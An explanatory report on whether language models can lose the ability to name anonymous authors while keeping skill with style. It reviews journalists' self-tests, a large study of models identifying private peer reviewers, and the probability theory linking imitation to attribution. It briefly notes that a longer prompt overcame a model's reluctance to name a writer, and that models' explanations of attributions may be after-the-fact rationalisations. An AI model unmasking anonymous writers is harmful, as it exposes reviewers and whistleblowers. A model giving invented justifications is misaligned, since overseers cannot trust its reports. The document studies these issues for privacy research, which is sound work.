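# Can a language model lose the ability to recognise authors and keep its skill with style?

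## What does it mean to separate recognising a style from using it?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, can describe the tone of a letter, rewrite a report in a plainer voice or continue a story in the style of its opening. Many can also identify who wrote an unsigned text, an ability that researchers call authorship attribution. This ability exposes people who rely on anonymity, such as peer reviewers and whistleblowers, so a developer may want a model without it. But naming an author and editing an author's prose both draw on information about style, so removing one ability might damage the other.

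Suppose a magazine editor receives an unsigned essay that two people have revised. The first half has short, dry sentences, and the second half has long ones full of asides. The editor pastes the essay into a chat assistant and asks for the dry voice throughout. The model has to identify the patterns in the first half, find where the text departs from them and rewrite those places. None of these steps requires naming the author, though the same model might well answer correctly if the editor asked who wrote the essay.

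In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether language models could recognise her writing. She reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television series, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the book in training and recalled the passage rather than recognised his style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which the best model named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 peer reviews that had never been public.

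### Style and content

Style here means the regular choices of wording, syntax, punctuation and structure in a text, as distinct from its content. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues illustrate the difference in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* with a joke from social media about a graduate student who "feels like the victim of a home invasion" when he video calls his advisor from his apartment. They had a language model rewrite the joke in the style of Wikipedia, so that the student "experiences the interaction as an intrusion into his private living space". The content is roughly the same, but the rewrite loses the original style and the humour.

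Their working definition adds that style is distinctive relative to a person, a social group, a genre or a period. A contract and a text message differ in style whoever wrote them, but telling two contract lawyers apart by their writing takes a finer sense of style. In this report, "style recognition" means this finer ability to detect the features that set one writer's text apart from another's.

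Some linguists doubt that anyone can pull style and content apart completely, and a short piece of notation shows why the job is hard. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, give each author *a* two probability distributions. *C*ₐ covers what the author tends to write about. *S*ₐ(*t* | *c*) is the chance that the author, having decided to say *c*, produces exactly the text *t*, and this is where they locate style. The distribution of texts that a reader sees is a mixture of the two:

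*T*ₐ(*t*) = ∫ *S*ₐ(*t* | *c*) d*C*ₐ(*c*)

The probability that an author writes a particular text is a sum over everything the author might want to say, with the chance of this wording for each item weighted by how often the author says it. A model is trained only on the finished texts, so a clue to the author can come from what the author says or from how the author words it. In the study by Desai and colleagues, a model correctly named a reviewer for a scientific journal who had described himself in the review as "primarily a wellbeing researcher". The model's explanation cited that remark, which is content, and his British spelling, which is style. The correct name alone does not show how much each contributed.

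### Five operations on style

Describing a style is the simplest operation. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) prompts a model to summarise an author's writing style in one paragraph, focusing on how the author writes and not on the subject matter. The writing assistant in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) also describes style. It lists five distinctive features of a user's prose and consults the list before suggesting the next sentence.

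Verification means judging whether two texts have the same author, without identifying that author. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis*, make the same distinction between verification and attribution, which means identifying who wrote a text. A teacher who compares a suspicious essay with a student's earlier work is doing verification.

A computer can often tell whether two texts share an author without knowing any names. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used a program called LUAR, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, and measured the distance between the lists for pairs of Amazon reviews. The average distance was 0.197 for pairs by the same reviewer and 0.371 for pairs by different reviewers. The researchers counted any pair closer than 0.265 as the work of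 one author. In about 96% of cases, a same-author pair lay closer together than a different-author pair. This shows that texts can be compared without knowing who wrote them, but LUAR is a specialised tool, so the result doesn't show how a chat model compares them.

The editor's job in the opening example is similar. In *Better Call Claude* (2025), researchers had models compare style within a single document. They gave the models a series of sentences and asked where the style changed, telling them to ignore topic.

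Imitation from samples is easily confused with imitation by name. In imitation from samples, the user supplies some of the person's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tests this on more than 400 everyday authors. The model receives a few texts by one author and a summary of what a new text should say, and has to write that text in the author's style. In imitation by name, the user supplies only a name. Desai and colleagues gave a model only a username and a forum and had it write Reddit comments in the style of that account, so anything it reproduced of the person's style had to come from training.

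Attribution, or naming a text's author, is the operation that threatens anonymity. Wang and colleagues write it as finding the author with the highest *P*(*a* | *t*), the probability of an author given a text. Imitating an author means drawing a text from *P*(*t* | *a*), the probability of a text given an author.

| Operation | Example of a request | What the user supplies | What the model must already have learned about the person |
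|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a style | "What is distinctive about the way this letter reads?" | One text | Nothing |
| Comparing two texts | "Did one person write both of these reviews?" | Two texts | Nothing |
| Imitating from samples | "Write the next newsletter in the voice of these three." | Samples and a subject | Nothing |
| Imitating by name | "Describe a storm as Joyce Carol Oates would." | A name and a subject | How the person writes, in a form that the name can call up |
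| Naming the author | "Who wrote this?" | One text | How the person writes or what they write about, in a form that leads from the text to the name |

"Nothing" in the last column is a minimum. Gupta and Ishihara point out that many earlier studies of imitation chose canonical authors, politicians and celebrities, whose public writing a model may have absorbed in bulk. Three samples of a famous columnist's writing may work partly by letting the model identify the columnist, as a name would. A clean test of imitation from samples therefore needs people the model has never come across. One way to find them is to use the familiarity rating from Desai and colleagues, who gave a model only a name or username and asked it to rate from 0 to 3 how well it knew the person.

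In one example from Piper's article, Claude may have recognised a writer's style but failed to name the writer. Piper gave it some remarks by a friend who has published very little. It did not name the friend, but named two other people from the same chat channel, including Piper. Piper thinks this is because friends pick up one another's habits of style. A commenter under the article suggested instead that Piper's name may come up first because she is known for playing this guessing game with models.

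The boundary between comparing and naming also depends on what the user supplies. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) distinguishes the closed form of attribution, where the true author is on a list of candidates, from the open form, where the author may not be on the list. If the user supplies writing by every candidate, a model can solve the closed form by comparison alone. For example, an employer could give a model an anonymous complaint and emails from each member of staff, and the model would not need to know anything about the staff beforehand.

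### Taking an ability away

Developers can limit attribution in three main ways. Refusal training shows a model examples of requests it should decline, so that it declines similar ones later. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that the model can no longer use chosen knowledge or a chosen ability. Training-data removal takes a person's writing out of the text before a developer trains a model on it.

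A model that declines to name an author may still be able to identify them. Piper met some reluctance when she submitted her old college application essay, but a slightly longer prompt overcame it. *Truesight*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong for measuring what models infer about writers, would address this gap between what a model has learned and what it will state by making the model choose from fixed options or by reading the probability it assigns to each. *Truesight* reports no results, as nobody had yet built the benchmark. Data removal, by contrast, works only on future models. Desai and colleagues note that when a person deletes their old posts, the weights of existing models don't change.

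Whatever the method, it is important to measure how much worse the model performs on wanted tasks after someone has suppressed or removed the unwanted ability. If a model made 82 of 100 test essays consistent in voice before the change and 76 after it, the loss on that task is six essays in a hundred. For unlearning, researchers usually define in advance a forget set of what the model should lose, such as the link between a thousand bloggers and their prose, and a retain set of what it should keep, such as editing and summarising.

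If removing a model's ability to recognise authors also weakened its skill with style, that would suggest the two abilities are entangled, meaning that they rely on the same knowledge or internal features. *Truesight* gives a reason to expect some entanglement. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and who is writing is a strong guide to what comes next, so training should push the model towards working out the author. This argument is plausible, but it leaves open whether the model needs to connect the style to a name. A model could predict the next sentence of an unsigned essay fairly well by registering that the writer drops subjects and likes semicolons.

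### Four claims about cost

The claim that nobody can remove a model's ability to identify authors without weakening its other capabilities could mean any of four things, depending on how much is removed. They appear below from the weakest intervention to the strongest. The claim generally needs more evidence for weaker interventions, because it would be more surprising if they did damage.

Two rules apply to all four claims. Losing the targeted ability does not count as damage, because otherwise every claim would be true by definition. A drop in scores counts only if it is larger than the same amount of retraining on something unrelated would cause. "Cannot" is also a strong word. Damage from one clumsy method is evidence about that method, but a single method that permanently removed the ability and left the wanted tasks intact would refute the claim in question.

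1. Suppressing the answer "X wrote this" costs something. Here the developer leaves the model's knowledge alone and trains it to decline. Lower scores on editing or on describing tone would support the claim, and so would a habit of turning away harmless requests, such as the editor's. If a model reliably declined to name authors and did everything else as well as before, that would count against it.

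2. Removing the link between names and styles costs something. The model would still register how a text reads, with no path from there to a person. Imitation by name would go too, almost inevitably, and whether that is a loss depends on whether anyone wanted it. Plenty of people do want a paragraph in the manner of Joyce Carol Oates, and few have a good reason to want one in the manner of a particular Reddit user. The telling evidence lies in tasks where no name appears. If a model without the link got worse at continuing an unsigned draft in its own voice, the claim would gain support. It would lose support if forced choices and persistent prompting failed to bring the names back while description, comparison and imitation from samples all held up.

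3. Removing the comparison of authors costs something. A developer might go this far because of cases like the employer with the folder of emails. Checking a student's essay against earlier work would suffer at once, since that check is itself a comparison of authors. What needs testing is whether the damage spreads. Suppose a model could no longer tell whether two separate texts share an author. If it could still find the sentence where an essay changes voice, the two skills come apart and the claim is in trouble; if both skills failed together, the claim would look right.

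4. Removing fine style recognition altogether costs something. The model would keep the difference between a contract and a text message and lose the difference between two lawyers. Evidence for a cost would be edits that flatten every writer into the model's default voice, the recognisable manner in which a chat model writes whatever style the user requests. Evidence against it would be a model that failed every test of telling individuals apart and still returned the editor's essay sounding like its author. The line between fine and coarse may be hard to hold in practice. Wegmann and colleagues found that representations of style built to match texts by the same author also grouped essays from an English test by the writers' native language, so a method aimed at individuals could take group-level style with it, and a fair test would have to measure both.

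## How well do current models name authors, and how much of that is style?

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised Kelsey Piper from a 125-word passage in the opening of a column about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian political comedy. ChatGPT wrongly guessed the political writer Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper wrote in The Argument that identifying her was not impossible, because she has published a lot and the passage is clearly the start of a political column, which narrows the field.

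The results for writing unlike her published work surprised Piper more. Claude named her from a progress report on a pupil's essays, where ChatGPT guessed Freddie deBoer and Gemini guessed Duncan Sabien. It also named her from a film review, though she had never published one, and from about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel. Both Claude and ChatGPT named her from a college application essay written 15 years earlier, though she conceded that its subject, a school debate, may have been a clue. A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had attributed the film review to someone else.

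When Piper gave Claude more remarks by her friend from the chat channel, it named other mutual friends, and it attributed a second friend's writing to a third. This suggests that a model could also reach a correct answer by placing a text within a group of people who write alike and discuss the same things, then naming the group's most prolific writer. That method would often be right for Piper and nearly always wrong for her friends, and it would require a less precise sense of style than telling the members apart.

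Other writers soon repeated the test. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, who reported that Claude identified her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. She said it needed fewer words of a eulogy for her mother, even after she had cut the most specific biographical details. These tests are cleaner than the one Semafor reported, which used a passage from a published book.

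In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) described a harder case. Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, wrote an account of a jiu-jitsu move the day before he published the post. He had hardly ever mentioned the sport online, yet Claude reliably named him, and he attributed this purely to style. However, his prompt gave Claude a good deal of help. In it, he told Claude that it had consistently identified him from his published writing, and that another copy of Claude had already guessed his name in the same conversation. This suggested that the author's prose was in Claude's training data, which rules out nearly everyone who does jiu-jitsu. The prompt also contained well over a hundred words of Stevens's own writing. He found that the prompt alone did not produce his name, so the jiu-jitsu passage contributed something, but the test doesn't show how much.

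In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens reported that the result did not hold for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which refused more often and never named him when it did guess. People who tried his original experiment on Opus 4.7 also got very different success rates. One commenter found that Opus 4.8 identified them from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but did not name them in its first twenty guesses for another piece, which Opus 4.7 had attributed correctly.

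### What self-tests leave open

These reports establish that a model can sometimes name the author of an unpublished text. They don't show how often, because people are more likely to write about the result when the model names them. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists several more successes, including ones for Olli Järviniemi and the blogger Linch, but it doesn't record everyone who tried. A commenter under Stevens's follow-up thought that about half of the readers had confirmed the ability and half had found the opposite.

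Writers also can't learn from their own texts how often a model attributes other people's texts to them. Suppose Claude recognised everything Piper wrote, but also named her as the author of one in a hundred texts by other people. If an employer submitted 1,000 anonymous complaints, one of them hers, Claude would name her for about eleven and be right about one. Such errors did occur in Piper's experiment with her friends, but a handful of passages is too few to estimate a rate.

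The model may also get the name from somewhere other than the text. Piper guarded against this by turning off memory and using a private chat. She also asked a friend to repeat the test on his computer, and tried it through the API, which bypasses the chat app. When one of her readers tried the test, Claude kept guessing Alexander, Yglesias and others. The reader then noticed that most of these names were listed in the personal preferences that the app sends with each chat. Once the reader deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time.

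Even without such a leak, the wording of a prompt can help a model name the author. In her prompt for the film review, Piper described the passage as part of a series of tests of how many words Claude needed to identify the writer. If the model already associated her with this guessing game, as one commenter suggested, that description was a clue to her identity.

### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues avoided most of these problems by assembling large sets of texts and scoring every answer. Their main set is 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers judge one another's papers anonymously. Neither the reviews nor the names of their writers had ever been public. Hal Daumé III, a member of the team, had co-chaired the conference's programme, and only he had access to the reviews. Four of his colleagues and two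 doctoral students contributed another 398 reviews they had written for other conferences and workshops.

The remaining texts were journal reviews, papers on language processing, fiction and Reddit comments made public after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. That model therefore cannot have seen them in training. This is less certain for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts. But it did at least as well on the private reviews, where it could not have memorised the answers.

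The researchers gave each model a single text, with bylines and other direct signs of identity removed. The prompt asked for the author's name, supporting quotations and a confidence level, and told the model to give its best guess even if unsure. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The researchers used the API because, in an early run, Claude's command-line tool had quoted the account owner's email address when attributing a text by that owner.

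The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person.

| Kind of text | Number of texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
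| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Fiction | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

A random guess among the 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have the list. The scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls from 55.4% to 50.1%, still far above chance.

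A paper counts as a success if the model names any one of its authors, so the model has eight chances on a paper with eight authors. The low scores on journal reviews partly reflect AI use and how well known the reviewers are. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and the models rarely named the people who had submitted those. Excluding the flagged reviews raises Fable 5.2's score from 21% to 39%. It reached 78% on the 90 reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers are often prominent.

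### Who gets named

Accuracy varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Fable 5.2 named the Reddit account behind 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, compared with 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. Accuracy also varied by forum. The model named the account for 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++ but only 13% in one on anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI developers may take more training data from programming forums because that data helps with coding.

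Frequent posters also raise the average, since they are easier to name and contribute more comments. If every user counts equally, Fable 5.2's score on Reddit drops from 31% to 24%. It named 26% of the users at least once.

Fiction shows the same pattern. The researchers measured fame by an author's number of ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed all 34 stories by authors with at least 10,000 ratings, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4% of those by authors with no profile on the site.

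The model's own rating of how familiar it is with a person, from 0 to 3, is a better predictor than any of these. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, but it correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3. The researchers also compared predictors on Reddit by AUC, which here is the chance that an account the model can identify scores higher than one it cannot, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount a user had posted.

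The likely explanation is that the model learned more about people whose writing was common in its training data. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, because the companies don't publish that data. For the ICML reviewers, the researchers instead counted how often each name appears near the name of a machine learning conference in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. These counts correlated only moderately with how often Fable 5.2 named each reviewer (0.31, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), but more strongly than the reviewer's number of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11) did.

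Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. These figures are rough because each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer stories may also have had better-known authors. Still, they suggest that most writers are unlikely to be recognised from 125 words, as Piper was.

Letting a model generate more reasoning text before it answers helps mainly with people who are slightly familiar to it. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 at several levels of reasoning effort on comments from 216 Reddit accounts. For accounts it had rated very familiar, it was right about 90% of the time at every level. For those it had rated slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest level to 38% at the highest. It named none of the accounts it had rated unfamiliar until the highest level, where it named 8%. The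 slightly familiar group contained only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most in that group. This matters for any attempt to remove the ability, because a model that fails to name someone in a quick answer may still have learned enough to succeed with more effort.

The models differ most in how well their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tend to be underconfident. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. It reported at least 25% confidence on a quarter of the texts, and it was right on 87% of those. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, reported an average confidence of 43% and was right about 5% of the time.

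Someone trying to unmask a writer could therefore discard Fable 5.2's hesitant answers and rely on the rest, which makes the threat to anonymity greater than the 31% for Reddit or the 32% for fiction suggests. But the 87% would not hold for every collection of texts. If the texts were complaints by people who have never published anything, the model could correctly name few of the writers, so a larger share of its confident answers would be wrong.

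In five separate runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named the right author every time for 25% of the comments and a wrong one every time for 63%, so luck made a difference for only 12%. When its answer changed between runs, it usually changed from one wrong name to another.

### Separating style from content

None of this shows how the models recognise authors. A writer who appears often in the training data has left evidence there of both favourite subjects and sentence rhythm, so familiarity would help a model recognise either. When Fable 5.2 attributed a *New Yorker* story to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, its explanation cited "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". Desai and colleagues ran three further experiments to try to separate style from subject matter.

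A reviewer citing their own papers is one of the plainest clues to identity that content can give. This happened in 106 of the 1,559 public journal reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those and 17% of the others. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because reviewers with many papers to cite are likely to appear more often in the model's training data. Self-citations are also too rare to explain most of Fable 5.2's correct answers on these reviews, since only about a quarter came from reviews that contained one.

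In the second experiment, the researchers measured how often a model could name one of a paper's authors from its topic alone. They took 34 papers on language processing that appeared after Opus 5.5's training data ended and that Pangram labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. It did so for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it.

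The last step, from 53% to 76%, does not isolate the contribution of style. The full text of a paper also adds a great deal of content to the abstract, including the data, the methods and the earlier work the paper builds on. The researchers had removed the bibliography and the acknowledgements, but they left the citations in the body, including any to the authors' own work. The question also changed, because the prompt in the topic versions stated explicitly that the model was not being asked who wrote the paper. A model might give different names for "who works on this?" and "who wrote this?" even from the same text. Some of the earlier rise could also come from style, since the abstract is already a sample of the authors' prose. The sample is small too, and the last step amounts to eight of the 34 papers.

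The contrast was sharper in a similar test on reviews. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer in 2% of 789 cases from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and in 28% from the review itself. The abstract is someone else's writing, and many specialists could have reviewed any given paper, so knowing the field is not enough to identify the reviewer. But a review contains more than style. It also shows which objections the reviewer cares about and which earlier studies they think of, and reviewers sometimes describe their own background.

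The third experiment comes closest to isolating style. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the meaning the same. They then had Opus 5.5 and Argon name the authors again. The table shows the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over the two rewrites.

| Kind of text | Correct on the original (%) | Correct after rewriting (%) |
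|---|---|---|
| Private reviews (without ICML) | 41.2 | 15.6 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Public journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Fiction | 20.1 | 16.3 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 |

The model lost more than 60% of its correct answers on the private reviews and about a tenth on papers. Argon's own results were similar on the private reviews, where the share of correct answers fell from 40.7% to 14.9%, but showed a larger drop on papers, from 31.7% to 25%.

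The column on the right only approximates how well the models can name authors from content alone, because rewriting probably leaves some of the style and removes some of the content. A rewrite can preserve the order in which the author makes points, for example, or blur a telling detail while changing the sentence around it. The rewritten texts are also partly AI prose, and the models did badly on AI-generated texts in general when the prompt asked for a human author. Some of the loss may therefore come from the text sounding like a chatbot rather than from losing the author's habits.

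Still, rewording reduced correct answers much more for private reviews than for papers. A research paper's topic helps identify its authors, and rewording doesn't change the topic. A review has fewer such clues because it discusses someone else's project. That doesn't fully explain the difference, since the public journal reviews lost less than a third of their correct answers. The private reviews came from only six people, and two senior reviewers wrote 174 of the 266 ordinary ones, so the steep fall may reflect how recognisable those few writers are. The public reviews came from many disciplines outside AI, where a narrow specialism may identify the reviewer.

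Rewriting a story hides its author somewhat less well when the author is famous. Opus 5.5 had rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named that author for 32 of the originals and for an average of 27.5 of the rewrites.

Nobody has run these three experiments on the ICML reviews, because the project's ethics approval did not cover them. It is therefore unknown how much of the study's best-known number, 55%, comes from style and how much from content. The other private reviews are the nearest comparison, and they suggest that wording matters a lot. But six volunteers are too few to support firm conclusions about 3,342 reviewers, and the rewriting experiment did not include Fable 5.2.

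These results help show whether a developer can remove a model's ability to name authors without harming its skill with style. Where a model names authors by their subject, as it seems to do for many papers, a developer could remove the link between a research topic and a name without affecting anything that helps with editing or tone. Similarly, a model that had lost all fine sense of style would still identify many researchers. The private reviews are a harder case. If the model got the name from the wording, then naming and editing at least start from the same information, but it is not yet clear whether they use it in the same way.

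### Whether the explanations reveal the cues

A model's explanation of how it identified an author may not be accurate. Piper described the justifications she received as often "absolute nonsense". Claude justified attributing a review of *To Be or Not to Be* to her by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement she has ties to, famously love the film, which she doubts. ChatGPT claimed that her college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper believes that the models pick up tiny habits in the prose and then produce detective-style reasoning to go with the answer.

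Desai and colleagues collected the explanations that four models gave for their answers on ICML reviews, extracted claims about the outside world, and had Gemini 4 Argon check them using Google Search. It judged 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess to be supported.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of statements. The check covered only claims that a search could confirm or contradict, such as that a certain researcher has published on a certain method, and there was fewer than one such claim for every two explanations. Most of what the models wrote described the review itself or speculated about the reviewer, and ChatGPT's remark about Piper's future career would count as speculation. One of the models that wrote explanations also judged all of them, and the study did not cover Fable 5.2, whose explanations came later.

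More fundamentally, a claim can be true without having influenced the answer. A model might identify a reviewer from an unusual use of semicolons, then justify the name by citing that person's three papers on the method under discussion. The papers exist, so the claim passes the check, but the model would have given the same name without them. A high accuracy score therefore shows that the model has learned real facts about the people it names, but not which of those facts, if any, led to the name.

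In the same study, Fable 5.2's explanations mentioned earlier work and technical reasoning more often when its answer was right, and the review's form or layout more often when it was wrong. This could mean that content is the better guide to a reviewer's identity, but the same doubt applies here. A model that has already identified the right person may cite that person's work to explain its answer, while a model that hasn't recognised anyone may describe the layout because it has nothing else to cite.

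The consistency of the explanations also does little to show that they are correct, because repeating a plausible explanation doesn't make it more likely to be the real cause of the attribution. When Argon attributed the same text repeatedly, the evidence it cited overlapped almost completely (0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its choice of the decisive factor overlapped less (0.79). Between Argon and Opus 5.5, the figures were 0.85 and 0.67. Models can therefore agree on what is noticeable in a text and still disagree about which factor decided the attribution.

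A better method is to change the supposed clue and see whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this in another part of their study, where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before the arrival of language models. The researchers then took 190 documents that contained dates and replaced every year with 2026. If Opus 5.5 had relied on the dates, many of its verdicts should have changed. It changed at most four of the 190 on who wrote the prose and at most four on who had the ideas, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. The same method would work for naming people. For the wellbeing researcher, someone could change the British spelling to American and keep his description of himself, then restore the spelling and delete the description, asking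 the model again each time.

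## Does the ability to imitate a style imply the ability to recognise it?

To continue an essay in Jane Austen's style, a model must have learned which words she would probably use next, so it could in principle check whether a new page fits her habits. If the ability to imitate always made this check possible, a developer could not remove recognition and keep imitation, because the remaining ability would be enough to rebuild recognition. Probability theory supports a version of this argument, and researchers have made it work in practice. But the result is a comparison between texts, which is not enough to name an author.

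### Why predicting the next word involves the author

A language model learns from text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model gives every possible token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and halving *p* adds about 0.69 nats.

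Suppose half the reviews in a collection come from someone who ends 60% of clauses with a semicolon, and half from someone who does so 10% of the time. Both use a full stop otherwise. A model that cannot tell the two apart minimises its loss by always giving the semicolon a probability of 35%, and its average loss at those points is 0.65 nats. A model that can tell which reviewer is writing can use the right probability for each, which lowers the average loss to 0.50 nats. Training therefore favours any internal processing that separates the two reviewers.

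The same reasoning applies to any number of authors. If *s* is the text so far and *w* is the next token, the best possible prediction is

*P*(*w* | *s*) = Σₐ *P*(*w* | *s*, *a*) *P*(*a* | *s*)

This is an average of what each author *a* would write next, weighted by *P*(*a* | *s*), the probability that *a* wrote the text so far. Those probabilities are an answer to "who wrote this?" *LLM One-Shot Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar hypothesis, that models trained to predict the next token learn about style because they need it to continue a text coherently.

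But the formula only constrains the predictions, and a model can make the right predictions without representing individual people. If twenty reviewers share the semicolon habit and write alike in other ways, the model can treat them as one writer without predicting any worse. Learning names also doesn't improve its predictions unless names appear in the training text. When they do, a byline helps the model predict the column below it, and the text of a letter helps it predict the signature.

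### From imitation to attribution

Imitation needs *P*(*t* | *a*), the probability of a text given its author, and attribution needs the reverse, *P*(*a* | *t*). Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

*P*(*a* | *t*) = *P*(*t* | *a*) *P*(*a*) / Σ_b *P*(*t* | *b*) *P*(*b*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the prior, how likely author *a* was before anyone read the text, and the sum runs over all candidates *b*. The sum is the same for every author, so the best guess is the author with the highest *P*(*t* | *a*) *P*(*a*). A model that assigns the right probabilities to every author's prose therefore contains everything needed to attribute that prose except the prior.

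Tiny differences are enough, because they add up over a text. Suppose the true author's distribution fits a text better than any rival's by 0.05 nats per token on average, which means it gives each token about 5% more probability. No reader would notice that in a single word, but over 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, the difference grows to 10 nats. The odds are then *e*¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, in favour of the true author against any one rival.

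Identification is much less certain when there are many candidate authors. With 10,000 equally likely candidates, the probability of the true author is 22,026 / (22,026 + 9,999), or about 0.69. The table shows how quickly this probability changes with length.

| Length of text | Lead of the true author | Odds against any one rival | Probability among 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 nats | 148 to 1 | 0.015 |
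| 200 tokens | 10 nats | 22,000 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 300 tokens | 15 nats | 3.3 million to 1 | 0.997 |
| 400 tokens | 20 nats | 485 million to 1 | more than 0.999 |

The lead of 0.05 nats is illustrative, and the example's simplifications mostly make attribution look easier than it is. It assumes that the true author is on the list, that the model's probabilities are accurate for all 10,000 people, and that every rival falls short by the same amount. If one rival in a hundred fell only 5 nats short over the 200 tokens, the true author's probability would drop from 0.69 to 0.47. A few friends who write alike, such as the members of Kelsey Piper's chat channel, could lower it more than thousands of strangers could.

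Real candidates are also not equally likely. If someone is a hundred times less likely than each rival under the prior, the text has to provide another 4.6 nats (ln 100) of evidence to make up for it, which takes about 92 more tokens. An obscure columnist is therefore harder to name than a famous one, even if the model has learned both styles equally well.

Subject matter could also explain some or all of the lead, so a model could attribute texts this way with very little sense of style.

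### Attributing texts by how well a model predicts them

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested the idea on eight novelists, including Austen, Dickens, Melville and Twain. For each novelist, they trained a small model from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They held back one randomly chosen book by each author and trained that author's model on 643,041 tokens from the others. They stopped training each model once its loss fell to 3.0, so that none had an advantage, and then measured how well all eight models predicted the held-back books.

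In all ten repetitions, the model trained on a book's author predicted that book best. The fifteenth *Oz* book was once credited to L. Frank Baum but is now generally attributed to his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson, and the model trained on Thompson predicted it better than the one trained on Baum. Each of these two models also predicted a non-Oz book by its own author better than the other model did, so they had learned more than the vocabulary of Oz.

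To find out what the models had learned, the researchers repeated the training on altered books. In one version, they kept only the content words and replaced every function word, such as "the" or "of", with a placeholder. The models still reliably distinguished the author's work from other people's for six of the eight novelists. With only the function words left, they did so for five. When the researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so that a model saw only sequences such as article, adjective, noun, the number fell to three.

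The function-word result is the best evidence here that the models had learned style. The content words would have included characters' names, and a model trained on *Oz* books would easily predict "Dorothy". Function words carry little information about plot, yet they were often enough to identify the author. But none of the altered versions worked as well as the full text, and the difference between content words and function words was small enough to be chance.

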